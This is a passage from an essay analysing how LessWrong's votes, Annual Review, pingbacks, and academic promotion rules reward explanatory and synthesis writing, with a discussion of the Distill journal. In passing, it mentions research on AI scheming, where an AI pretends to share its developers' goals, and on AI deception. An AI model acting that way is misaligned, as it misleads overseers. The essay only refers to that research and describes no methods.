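Losing that sign would hurt human explainers especially, since clear writing is much of what they offer. Detection software may also be more likely to flag their posts, if a neutral, orderly account of someone else's work resembles the default style of an AI assistant. The moderators' response to one well-known author suggests they don't want to flag careful writers. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda dictates rough drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He feared he would have to label several popular posts as AI-written, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. Moderators told him that the posts were fine and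 that their detector had given all of them a score of zero. When he suggested that authors could declare that they stood by every word, a moderator replied that people, including many with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true.

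## What the Annual Review and later links reward

Most votes on a post, and any decision to curate it, come before anyone can tell whether it will last. In the Annual Review, LessWrong's users reassess posts that are one to two years old. This should favor a good explanatory post about a settled idea, because new readers still need it after the excitement has faded.

### From nomination to final vote

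Raemon, a member of the site's team, described several purposes for the Review when launching it for 2023's posts (Raemon 2024, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*). These included listing the year's best posts and giving writers a reason to aim for work that lasts. Raemon cared most about a side effect, which is that people who spend two months arguing over old posts start fitting separate ideas together into a bigger picture. This is roughly what someone writing a synthesis does.

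The process has three stages:

1. **Nomination (two weeks).** Users cast preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward.
2. **Discussion (four weeks).** Users write reviews of the posts, and those with at least one written review go forward.
3. **Final voting (two weeks).** Users vote again, with the reviews displayed beside each post.

The fifty posts with the most votes go into the Best of LessWrong collection. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* give figures for two of the last three rounds:

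| | 2022 posts | 2023 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,330 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 579 | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive final total | 161 | 209 | 196 |
| Featured | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Voters | 333 | 408 | 363 |

Many posts drop out because nobody reviews them. Of the 363 posts from 2022 that reached the discussion stage, 195 got no reviews. An explainer that hundreds of people found useful can fail at this point if none of them writes even a short review. Authors can review their own posts, and at least six of the reviews of 2022 posts that won prizes were self-reviews.

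The results for 2024's posts came out in February 2026. The last five Reviews all opened between 1 and 5 December, but by 5 December 2026 there was no sign of an announcement of the Review for 2025's posts.

### What a vote costs

In the final stage, each voter has 500 points to spend. *Vote in the LessWrong review!* sets out three sizes of vote. A vote of size *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so larger votes use disproportionately more.

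| Size of vote | Meaning | Cost in points | Votes that 500 points buy | Total they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | Quite important | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | Extremely important | 45 | 11 | 99 |

Anyone who uses more points than they have gets all their votes scaled down in proportion. The number of points each vote size requires encourages people to spread their points widely and save the largest votes for a few favourites.

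The Annual Review gives strong opinions even more weight than karma does. For a user with 10,000 karma, a strong vote on an ordinary post is worth four and a half times as much as a normal one, whereas the largest Review vote is worth nine times as much as the smallest. Before any weighting by karma, a post that four people think is extremely important scores higher than one that thirty-five people think is good, and a widely useful explainer could easily be the second kind.

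The wording of the voting instructions may also matter. For 2023's posts, Raemon described a vote of 9 as meaning "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Someone might call an explainer extremely important because it taught them a whole field, yet hesitate to call it intellectual progress. Raemon's first suggested question for reviewers is what the post adds to the conversation, which also favours new ideas. The next is how the post affected the reviewer's thinking and actions, and a good explainer should do well on that.

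Many of the people explainers help most cannot vote in the Annual Review. Only users who had joined before 1 January 2023 could vote on posts from 2023, so nobody who discovered LessWrong through an explainer published that year could vote for that explainer.

Votes from users with more karma also carry more weight. Up to the 2022 Review, each vote from a user with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other users' votes. These users made up 36% of voters in the 2022 Review and cast 56% of the votes. If their votes were about the same size as other people's before weighting, tripling them would have given this group 79% of the total. Raemon thought the jump at 1,000 karma was arbitrary, and since the 2023 Review the site has instead multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. Most long-standing users have a multiplier of about 8 or 9, and a few have 14.

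### Prizes and a permanent place

*Prizes for the 2021 Review* lists what the organisers paid authors for the best posts of 2021. The top two posts earned $800 each, the next eight $600, and another 17 earned $400. A longer list of honourable mentions earned $100 each. Raemon chose the cutoffs by looking for gaps in the vote totals and made some personal judgments near the bottom.

Explanatory posts won some of this money, mostly in the lowest tier. The essay on how trees evolved, by the Inkhaven coach eukaryote, earned $400. "EfficientZero: How It Works", which explains a game-playing AI system, earned $100, as did notes on a book about animal training and an explanation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

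Mark Xu won one of the two $800 prizes for an original post, "Strong Evidence is Common". Xu is one of Wentworth's two examples of a distiller, and had earlier written "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign", which explains an argument by Paul Christiano. Xu also shared a $600 prize with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra for the report on eliciting latent knowledge. This fits Wentworth's guess that Xu was explaining other people's work on the way to becoming a researcher.

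Raemon also gave $100 to Vanessa Kosoy for a post on infra-Bayesian physicalism that had received too few medium and large votes to qualify. Raemon admitted, "I don't even really understand Infra-Bayesianism," but whenever someone tried to explain the theory, Raemon got a sense of something that seemed likely to matter one day. Other people's explanations thus helped the original post win a prize.

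Raemon would have liked larger prizes but wasn't sure how much they motivated anyone, since many winners already had full-time jobs at organisations that gave them time to write. The money might matter more to someone who writes explanatory posts without such a job. For 2022's posts, the organisers instead gave reviewers 31 prizes of $50 to $200.

Posts that do well in the review also get a more lasting reward, a place in the collection. The printed books covered posts from 2018 to 2020, and since 2024 the top fifty posts of every year have had illustrated pages on the site. In *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*, kave (2024) explained that the team had sorted them into six "books", two of them about AI, and given the most accessible posts the most prominent positions. An explainer in the top fifty may therefore attract more readers than a technical post that ranked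 higher in the vote.

Long syntheses were less likely to get into the printed books. The organisers worked down the rankings until they ran out of room, skipping posts that didn't suit the format, such as Larks's annual review of AI charities, which was always extremely long and not very relevant three years later.

### The posts of 2022

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first among the posts of 2022. The highest-placed clearly explanatory post, "Introduction to abstract entropy", came 30th. The published rankings start from 0, so the places given here are one higher than the printed numbers.

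Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" came 5th in the Review, and Ringer's "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", which makes much the same point more briefly, came 39th. Both got into the collection. Their karma scores are much closer. Readers who enjoyed both could upvote one without limiting their vote for the other, but their votes in the Review were limited, and they may have saved their largest for the post they thought of as the source.

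"(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why", an overview of the whole field that summarises many research groups' agendas, fell further. It ranked 11th among the year's posts by inflation-adjusted karma but 56th in the Review, six places below the cutoff for the collection. By the time people voted on it in January 2024, some of the groups it described had probably moved on to other work.

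Other kinds of post can do just as badly in the review despite high karma. "MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy", an organisation's account of its own plans, had 325 karma, which put it among that year's fifty highest-scoring posts. Lightcone Infrastructure's listing shows no reviews for it, so it couldn't reach the final vote. It was also tied to a particular moment. An original argument can go out of date too, but people often keep debating it, whereas an old directory of who is working on what mainly needs replacing.

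Comparing explanatory posts with the other finalists helps with a problem that has affected most of the counts so far, which is that nobody knows what share of all posts are explanatory. Ten of the 161 ranked posts from 2022 seem, judging mainly by their titles, to be clear explainers or syntheses:

| Post | Place |
|---|---|
| "Introduction to abstract entropy" | 30 |
| "Models Don't 'Get Reward'" | 39 |
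| "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why" | 56 |
| "Six (and a half) intuitions for KL divergence" | 60 |
| "Trigger-Action Planning" | 61 |
| "Things that can kill you quickly: What everyone should know about first aid" | 79 |
| "Murphyjitsu: an Inner Simulator algorithm" | 90 |
| "Activated Charcoal for Hangover Prevention" | 104 |
| "Logical induction for software engineers" | 109 |
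| "Clarifying AI X-risk" | 134 |

If voters had ignored the type of post, we would expect about three of the ten explanatory posts to be in the top fifty, and two were. Two or fewer would get there by chance about a third of the time. So there is little sign that voters mark down explanatory posts that reach the final, although none of the ten came near the top. The comparison doesn't count good explainers that were eliminated earlier because nobody reviewed them.

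"Call For Distillers" came 110th, one place behind the explainer of logical induction.

### Four years of top fifties

Readers can sort other years the same way, using the rankings for 2022 and 2023, *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, and LessWrong's short summaries of the winning posts from 2024. The summaries cover 49 of the 50 winners.

The count follows three rules:

- A post is clearly explanatory if it mainly explains an existing idea or surveys a field.
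- Authors presenting their own new research count as original, even if the post summarises a longer report.
- Book reviews, histories, practical guides, restatements of the author's older ideas and posts that seem to mix explanation and argument about equally are borderline.

| Year of posts | Clearly explanatory | Borderline | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | 40 |
| 2022 | 2 | 3 | 45 |
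| 2023 | 5 | 6 | 39 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 44 |

Of the 199 posts, 12 (6%) are clearly explanatory, or 31 (16%) counting the borderline ones. The podcast of curated and popular posts gave similar figures, 5% and 19%. "Everything else" includes fiction and memoir as well as research and argument, so it is much broader than original alignment work. Someone else would probably classify several posts differently.

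2023 was the best year for explanatory posts. "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" came 14th and "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment" 24th. A short explanation of why most animals have two sexes came 31st, an introduction to a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn came 42nd, and "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety", a survey of current alignment research, came 46th.

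A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) updated and expanded the survey's list. It had 202 karma by March 2026 but isn't among the summaries of the winners for 2024. Most posts with about that much karma aren't there either. Seven posts from 2024 that had between 194 and 198 karma in April 2025, according to LessWrong, are also missing, and only one of them, a long account of the case that AI could cause human extinction, resembles a synthesis. Still, the second edition of a survey may have an extra disadvantage, because voters have already rewarded the idea of making one.

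The two clearly explanatory winners from 2024 have little in common. One is the long overview of ways to increase human intelligence, which is sixth on LessWrong's list, apparently ordered by votes. The other uses seven lines of all-caps pseudocode to explain Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Its example estimates the chance that the thing eating you in your tent is a bear.

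Explanatory posts seem to have done better in the earliest Reviews, if hard-to-classify posts are included. "Embedded Agents", the series opener with hand-drawn pictures, won the first Review, in which 59 people voted. In the *2019 Review*, "What failure looks like" came first and "Risks from Learned Optimization" second. The latter counts as explanatory if the commenter who called it a distillation was right. Scott Alexander's review of a book about cultural evolution came fourth.

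### Explainers against the posts they explain

Some of the ideas whose karma was compared earlier also placed in the Review. "Unplaced" posts don't appear in the published ranking, usually because they had too few nominations or no review.

| Idea | Original post | Explanatory post |
|---|---|---|
| What reward does in training | 5th (2022) | 39th (2022) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4th (2021) | Unplaced |
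| Finite factored sets | 24th (2021) | Unplaced |
| Shard theory | 49th (2022) | Unplaced |
| Open Agency Architecture | Unplaced | 24th (2023) |
| Natural abstractions | 90th and 120th (2021) | 14th (2023) |

The original did better in four of the six cases. The illustrated explainer "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures" was popular but did not reach the final vote, and neither did "Shard Theory: An Overview" or "Shard Theory in Nine Theses". McDougall's illustrated explainer of induction heads is also missing from the 2023 ranking, so illustrations alone don't seem to get a post through the review.

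The explainer of Open Agency Architecture, the proposal for AI whose safety people could check with proofs, clearly did better in the Annual Review than Davidad's own posts about it. Neither Davidad's original post nor the longer 2023 account placed, although the longer account had almost exactly as much karma as the explainer. In a review on the AI Alignment Forum, one of the explainer's authors recalled skimming Davidad's earlier post for 15 minutes and not really understanding it. The author was still pleased to have helped a complex, little-known plan reach more people. Another reviewer doubted the plan itself but thought the explainer described it reasonably well.

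The comparison for natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will tend to learn the same high-level concepts, is less fair because the two original posts in the table are only Wentworth's project introduction and progress update. A later original post by Wentworth and a co-author, "Natural Latents: The Math", came 17th in 2023, three places behind the synthesis. The synthesis also contains criticism, and its reviewer praised both the breakdown of the key claims and the "reasonable criticism".

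In other Alignment Forum reviews, people valued explanation in posts that count as original. One reviewer wrote that arguments about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, had been confusing and spread across many posts until Joe Carlsmith's report gathered them. Carlsmith's post announcing the report ranked 28th in the 2023 review. Another reviewer called a short post on testing AI models "a great explainer" and referred to it very often.

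A reading list for Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda was received less well, placing 118th. A reviewer who used it regularly with students still wasn't sure why anyone thought it belonged in the Review. So a resource can be useful every year without seeming like something that should win.

### The argument over an alignment review

In January 2023 the site's team published *Review AI Alignment posts*, which asked alignment researchers to use the Review as a trial for something closer to peer review. The team said many people had wished for a better review process in the field. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts that year, and the team expected the leading ones to influence new research for years.

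Rohin Shah, whom the post had named as one of those people, wasn't optimistic. Shah had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated points without arguing for them. Reviewers would need better judgment than the authors to fix this, and Shah didn't expect them to have it. Shah also predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, instead of examining its details, which would be useful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, felt the same way about an Alignment Forum review.

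One participant suggested splitting each review into two sections, one on whether the research mattered and one on its methods. Shah replied that academic reviewers assess both in principle but spend most of their effort on methods. Typical forum commenters rarely engaged with details and didn't know enough about machine learning to check a technical paper.

Another participant pointed out that reviewers can catch errors without being better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed that the original claim was too strong but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

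A member of the site's team found Shah's position self-defeating, arguing that if Shah and Shlegeris thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, they could write the reviews themselves. Even a few good reviews would help, the team member said, and more people might join each year. Readers could at least learn from a published review that researchers disagreed about whether a top-voted post was good. Shah answered that everyone already knew the field was divided.

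Shah did write technical reviews, but usually sent them privately to the people who wrote the papers. Making the reviews public would take perhaps ten times as much work, partly because he would have to explain them to readers with very different backgrounds. If the forums gave more credit for explanation, they might get more of the detailed reviews that Shah wanted.

Shah said detailed reviews are useful because a reviewer who has checked the evidence can tell readers whether it is stronger or weaker than it looks, and because hearing someone else explain a paper can reveal other ways of understanding it. A careful explanatory post can do both, which makes it a kind of review, though its author is unlikely to get credit for reviewing.

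In the same discussion, one critic of the forums wanted LessWrong to hire someone part-time to write an alignment newsletter and didn't think the job required Shah's competence. Another participant replied that "Summarizing well is really hard" and that having interesting opinions about the papers is even harder.

Two years later, some reviewers of 2023's posts did engage with details. The reviewer of the introduction to how neural networks learn questioned its claim that a mathematical property of a common type of network was unimportant, and discussed problems with the obvious workaround. Other reviewers mostly said how useful a post had been or restated their view of the research agenda behind it, much as Shah had predicted.

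One participant in the 2023 discussion thought it plausible that reviews of details are more useful soon after publication, while judgments about the big picture are better made two years later. Explainers would especially benefit from early reviews of details, which the Annual Review doesn't provide, because an error in an explainer can mislead many beginners in two years.

### Counting links from later posts

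The same critic preferred academic citations to votes. People upvote within days, sometimes before reading past the title, while citations build up as other researchers use the work. The critic wanted the Alignment Forum's front page to ignore ordinary votes and show the posts that had collected the most backlinks in recent months.

LessWrong already records these links as pingbacks. In December 2023, Raemon published a table of the year's posts under the title "2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count". Two of them show how far pingbacks and karma can differ:

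| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Pingbacks per 100 karma | Place in Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why" | 411 | 23 | 5.6 | 56 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | 273 | 96 | 35.2 | 43 |

The second post is an original argument by Nate Soares of MIRI. He warned that an AI's abilities might suddenly start to work in many new situations while its good behaviour did not, which he called the "sharp left turn". The overview has 50% more karma, but Soares's post has more than four times as many pingbacks and also did better in the Review.

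Soares made an argument that people could dispute and named it the "sharp left turn". Later finalists include "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model" and "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn". Anyone writing such a post has to link to Soares, even if they think the argument is wrong. A faithful overview seldom starts a debate, and a writer who learns about a research agenda from one will normally link to the people who proposed the agenda rather than to the overview.

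Explanatory posts don't always do this badly. "Shard Theory: An Overview" had nearly as many pingbacks per point of karma as the original introduction to shard theory. The overview came out first, so people who wanted to discuss the theory had few other summaries to link to. Udell's colleagues on the research team probably also linked to it in their own posts.

This problem applies to pingbacks generally, because they include links from an author's own later posts. Suppose someone publishes an original theory in ten parts and each part links to all the others. Every part then has nine pingbacks before anyone else has mentioned it, while a single explainer by an outsider starts with none. Self-links may reflect a researcher building on earlier work, but they don't show that anyone else is building on it. A fairer count would leave them out, along with links from the author's close collaborators.

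Missing links are also hard to interpret. The same critic complained that forum posts often contain few or no references, even when they present new theories. If writers often fail to link to research they have used, they probably fail even more often to link to the introduction that helped them understand it.

Most people who learn from an explainer never write a post. Suppose 200 beginners read an overview and 50 of them choose a research area because of it. Ten eventually publish on LessWrong, and all ten link to work in their area, but only one links to the overview. The overview gets one pingback, though it influenced 50 people's plans. Private recommendations don't create pingbacks either, so a teacher could send the same explainer to every new student for years without adding to its count.

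The Review can record some of this use if the teacher takes part. Raemon told reviewers that saying a post is great isn't very helpful, and gave a better example: "I've linked this to ~7 people and it helped them understand X".

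## How academic credit treats the same kind of work

A post that helped seven people understand something can do well in the Annual Review, but a university promotion committee will probably never hear about it. Academic credit differs from the forums' system in most of the ways that matter to someone writing an explainer or a synthesis.

| | The forums | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any public post, through karma, curation and the Annual Review | Mostly peer-reviewed publications, along with grants and teaching |
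| Who judges | Readers, moderators and Review voters, many of them not specialists | A few specialist reviewers and an editor, then hiring and promotion committees |
| Need for novelty | No general requirement, though moderators are stricter with newcomers | Usually essential for a research paper, more flexible for a survey |
| How long credit lasts | Karma comes mostly in the first days, but a place in Best of LessWrong is permanent | A publication stays on a CV for a whole career and can collect citations for decades |
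| What authors can exchange it for | Visibility, heavier votes and, in some years, small prizes | Academic jobs, promotion, tenure and research grants |

### The novelty test

Most academic journals and conferences send a submission to a few specialists, who recommend accepting or rejecting it. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, Rohin Shah said these reviewers look for significance and novelty as well as sound methods. He explained significance as trying to make progress on a problem that academia already considers important, and novelty as "not just regurgitating things that people previously said".

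An explainer of a single existing paper fails the novelty requirement almost by definition. If McDougall submitted the illustrated piece on induction heads to a machine-learning conference, a reviewer might agree that the mechanism was important and find no mistakes in the diagrams, but still recommend rejection because other researchers had already discovered it. Shah noted that bad reviewers often just call a paper insignificant or unoriginal, and that researchers disapprove of this unless the reviewer gives reasons most people would accept. Citing the original paper would be reason enough here, so even a careful reviewer would probably reject the explainer.

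A survey has a better chance of passing the test, because it can make a new comparison of existing work. Suppose ten research groups have each tested whether language models deceive people, each with a different definition of deception. A survey that sorts out the definitions might show that two apparently conflicting results are about different things, which none of the ten papers could have shown. A list of the papers with a paragraph about each would pass less easily, though a beginner might find it more useful.

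Computer science researchers often post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before any journal or conference has reviewed them. They can still do this with original research, but according to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section will now consider review articles, including surveys, and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media linked the change to a large number of AI-generated papers. On LessWrong, by contrast, an established user can still publish a survey on the day they finish writing it.

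### How promotion committees weigh explanation

Even after publication, a review may count for less than an original article. In *Academic Promotion of Physicians in Medical Schools*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2021) examined the rules at 13 medical schools in Taiwan. Most of the schools give a paper points by multiplying three numbers, which depend on the type of paper, the journal's standing and the author's position in the list of names.

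At National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, an original article gets 3 points for its type and a review gets 2. The first author's score is:

score = points for type × points for journal × 5

A journal in the top 10% of its field normally gets 8 points. A journal with an impact factor above 10 gets one and a half times its impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive. The leading gastroenterology journal had an impact factor of 29.8, which gives these scores:

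| First-author paper | Typical top-10% journal | Leading gastroenterology journal |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 120 | 672 |
| Review article | 80 | 448 |

An associate professor there needs more than 500 points to become a full professor. Five original articles in typical top-10% journals would be enough, but it would take seven reviews, and the university counts only one a year. Books earn no points at any of the 13 schools, so a textbook wouldn't help. *Faculty appointment and promotion in Taiwan's medical schools, a systematic analysis* (Yeh, Shulruf and colleagues, 2022) also found that schools using this kind of system score original research above other types of paper.

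The choice of journal can outweigh the penalty for writing a review. One review in the leading gastroenterology journal earns nearly as much credit as four original articles in typical top-10% journals. Review articles tend to attract many citations, and in 7 of the 29 specialties and subspecialties that Ma and colleagues list, the top-ranked journal has "Review" or "Reviews" in its title.

Elsewhere, those citations may not help an author much. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, analysed 532 policies on promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. Of these policies, 97% mention some kind of research output and 61% mention the number of publications, but 73% don't mention citations. Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a policy mentioned each criterion, so a heavily cited survey might still impress a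 committee. They also found that policies varied more within disciplines than between them, which makes the Taiwanese figures a little more relevant to computer science, though computer science committees may weigh reviews differently.

If committees count publications, a published review counts as much as an original article, whereas a forum explainer probably counts for nothing. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles, Schimanski and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 338 academics in the United States and Canada in 2018, asking them to rate from 1 to 6 how much performance reviews valued various factors. The total number of publications averaged 5.40 and the name recognition of the journals 4.83. Books averaged 4.34 among tenured staff and 3.74 among untenured staff, and book chapters averaged 3.61 and 3.14. Blog posts, preprints and open access were rated lowest.

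The survey recorded academics' beliefs about how their universities judge them, and it had no question about review articles. More than half of the respondents worked in the social sciences or humanities, where books probably matter more than they do in computer science. Older respondents thought blog posts counted for more than younger respondents did. Niles and colleagues suggest that junior staff may be too pessimistic, since promotion committee members tend to be older.

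Committee members seem to care most about peer review. In *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, 81% of biologists who serve on hiring, promotion or grant committees rated peer-reviewed publications as very or extremely important. Only 40% rated judging a preprint's credibility that highly, and a forum post has even less formal standing than a preprint.

Textbooks are the closest academic equivalent to a long explainer. AAUP's *How Should Textbook Authorship Count in Evaluating Scholarly Merit* reports that many of the larger American universities consider them unimportant for tenure and promotion, and that some academics even hold them against an author as a way of making money. Smaller teaching institutions are more likely to want textbook authors on their staff. Hewitt and Regoli's *Valuing textbook writing in academic personnel reviews* describes policies that treat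 textbooks as teaching aids or as a secondary kind of scholarship. But when Arnold asked tenured staff and department chairs about the scholarship that textbooks require, separately from how useful they expected a textbook to be, their regard for it was surprisingly high, so academics may respect a good textbook more than their universities' rules suggest.

Universities also reward explanation by paying people to teach, while the forums offer nothing comparable to a lecturer's salary. Teaching appears in 93% of the policies that Lim and colleagues studied, and all the Taiwanese medical schools offer a promotion track with a lower publication requirement for people who mainly teach. However, teaching credit rewards explaining things to a university's own students, so an online explainer for strangers fits less well. A committee might treat it as "service", the usual label for work that benefits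 a wider community. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2026 Bulletin* (2026) reports that committees often undervalue such work compared with research and teaching.

Some promotion guidelines have categories that could cover a forum post. *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work* quotes a list from Boise State University's business college that includes "other published articles" and published book reviews. Memorial University of Newfoundland's list includes papers in journals without peer review. A candidate could try to include a long synthesis from LessWrong under such headings, but would have to persuade the committee that it belonged there.

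### A journal for explanations

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who wrote *Research Debt*, tried to get academia to give explanation more credit. They were the founding editors of Distill, an online machine-learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. According to Distill, researchers who made interactive articles and other unusual work often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy paper" about it, which created extra work and divided readers' attention. Distill peer-reviewed and published the unusual version itself so that authors could list it as a real publication.

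Y Combinator's *Distill* accepted both new research and exposition. At its launch, the journal described articles explaining how neural networks use attention and how to visualise complicated data. In another early article, Gabriel Goh used interactive diagrams to explain momentum, a technique that speeds up the training of AI models. While building the diagrams, Goh discovered some gaps in their own thinking about momentum.

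In an update after about a year, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals. But it had published only 12 papers, so one or two highly cited papers could have raised the average a lot. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a small journal can more easily publish only papers that people will cite.

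Distill also had to follow some of academia's rules to gain academics' respect. It considered only articles that differed substantially from anything the author had formally published elsewhere, and it was cautious about work that had already appeared informally. An explainer already posted on LessWrong might therefore have had trouble being accepted, even though Distill didn't require the underlying idea to be new.

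Distill announced a separate prize meant to reward clear explanation wherever it appeared, with awards of $10,000 each to be given every year from 2018. The fund began with $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, whose share was $25,000 according to Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. The initial fund was enough for 12 prizes, each more than twelve times the top prize in LessWrong's 2021 Review.

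The prize's organisers received 59 submissions, some of them lecture series lasting many hours, and had no good way of judging them. In August 2018 they admitted that perfectionism had contributed to the delay and said they hoped to decide by Thanksgiving. They don't appear to have awarded the prize. LessWrong's organisers could share the work of judging with hundreds of voters.

### Why Distill paused

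In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. They no longer believed in their original plan, because publishing in the journal didn't seem to change how seriously most universities took an article (Distill, 2021). The more open-minded institutions would respect excellent work wherever it appeared, and the more conservative ones wouldn't accept it even from Distill. This was the editors' impression, and they gave no figures, but they had spent years trying to make the plan work.

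They also decided that a lack of places to publish had never been the main obstacle. A Distill article took enormous effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. riceissa makes a similar argument, that good exposition is rare because it is hard.

The shortage of skilled authors created a lot of work for the editors, all volunteers with other jobs. They sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving one article, about as long as it might have taken them to write a short one themselves. After helping an author for weeks, an editor might then have to reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have made the editor's decision look biased.

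The editors were also among the few people who liked writing this kind of article, so they wrote a noticeable share of the journal themselves. Critics saw this as self-promotion, and the editors held back several articles they thought readers would value. Forum authors don't have this problem, because nobody minds if the person who runs a website posts on it. The editors concluded that most authors should get informal comments from colleagues and then publish their work online themselves.

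Even so, Distill published work that might have been hard to publish in an academic venue. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight papers, including a visual introduction to Gaussian processes, a well-established statistical method. "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, is also on the list and is mainly an argument about alignment research, not an explainer.

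### Taking credit from a forum to a university

An explainer of one existing paper clearly does better on the forums than in academia. It can earn some karma on LessWrong, and occasionally a lot, but would have almost no chance of being accepted at a typical research conference.

Academia may give more credit for a synthesis than the forums do. "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" had only 15 karma on LessWrong in April 2025, but a university researcher who worked on it could list it as a publication, and later alignment papers cite it. A survey with a low forum score can therefore still be useful to specialists.

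Some syntheses have earned both karma and academic credit. "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions", which had 53 karma on LessWrong, also appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out in 2019 as both a series of forum posts and a preprint, and other researchers have cited it many times. If the commenter who called it a distillation was right, it is probably the most cited alignment synthesis. But its new terms and definitions would have given a reviewer good reason to call it novel.

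In each of these cases the authors also wrote an academic paper, and other academics cite that paper rather than the post. Universities didn't give academic credit for the karma. An author who starts with a forum post has to do extra work to get academic recognition, much like the researchers Distill wanted to help, who wrote proxy papers. The forum author may need to add references, describe how they chose their sources and make a stronger case that the comparison is new.

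That work is worthwhile for someone who wants a university job, but less so for an independent writer whose readers are all on LessWrong. It can also delay publication. The deception survey appeared on arXiv in August 2023, more than eight months before the journal published it. Under the current rule, it could not have gone on arXiv until a journal or conference accepted it, though it could have gone on LessWrong at any time.

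## Whether forum recognition leads to jobs and grants

University committees give little weight to forum posts. But alignment is a small field, and several of the people who hire for it also write on the forums, so they may already have read an applicant's explainer.

In the 2022 call for distillers, Wentworth described independent distillation as "inherently a very legible job", meaning that other people can easily see what a distiller has produced. A beginner who chose some research and explained it would soon have samples for a grant application, perhaps to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. (The second closed later that year, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.)

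An adjunct distiller first has to find a researcher to work with. Wentworth advised simply asking, which he thought people do too rarely. Someone with no past work to show could start by explaining some of the researcher's publications, or by interviewing the researcher and writing up the answers.

Wentworth expected many people to distill for a while and then move into research, as Mark Xu had planned to, and he thought this was a good strategy. He also expected people who specialised in distillation to become better at it.

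*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited people to prepare for that kind of specialisation. Groups of three or four would meet for six weeks, write distillations, and finish by discussing how to do "distillation work for a living". One applicant called distillation "my Plan B if research engineering doesn't work out". If many people felt the same way, the most able people would have become explainers only after failing to get the jobs they preferred.

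### A job explaining infra-Bayesianism

Twelve days before Wentworth's call, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. Demski had talked to several people who gave up on the existing explanations. Demski couldn't apply the theory with confidence even after working carefully through the first three posts.

Applicants had to be "capable of fully understanding the mathematics", which includes topology and measure theory. They also had to be good editors with good judgement about mathematical exposition. Demski didn't ask for publications, original results or a record on the forums. The work would probably include re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises.

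Some readers doubted that the offer would attract the right person. One with a mathematics background had also given up on the theory, and said the pay might matter to people who weren't sure it was worth their time. Another thought that a few 100-hour tasks might require $50,000 to $100,000. Others suggested bounties, but one commenter wouldn't take on such a long project for only a chance at a prize.

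Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and the full reply was "Yes". The answer may refer to Brittany Gelb, whose explanatory series began in 2025. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) says that MIRI, where Demski worked, first commissioned the work and that it then continued at CORAL, a research group. Gelb doesn't mention the 2022 advertisement, so this could have been a separate arrangement.

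Gelb had the right background. A university webpage from about 2023 lists Gelb as a mathematics PhD student at Rutgers who had been a lead writing tutor as an undergraduate.

The first post in the series shows what a paid explainer can add. One example is a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. A learner that assumes the flips are independent estimates the chance of heads from the results so far:

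estimate = (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2)

After the run of four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven flips, so it gives heads a 67% chance just before eight tails in a row. It makes the same kind of mistake after every long run because none of the patterns it can consider matches the coin. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for learners with this problem. One reader called the post the best explanation of the problem they had seen. Gelb thanked Vanessa Kosoy, who originated most of the theory, for suggesting the mathematical examples.

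The finished series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, has five main parts and four sets of proofs. MIRI commissioned it before any of the posts existed, so their low karma can't have influenced that decision.

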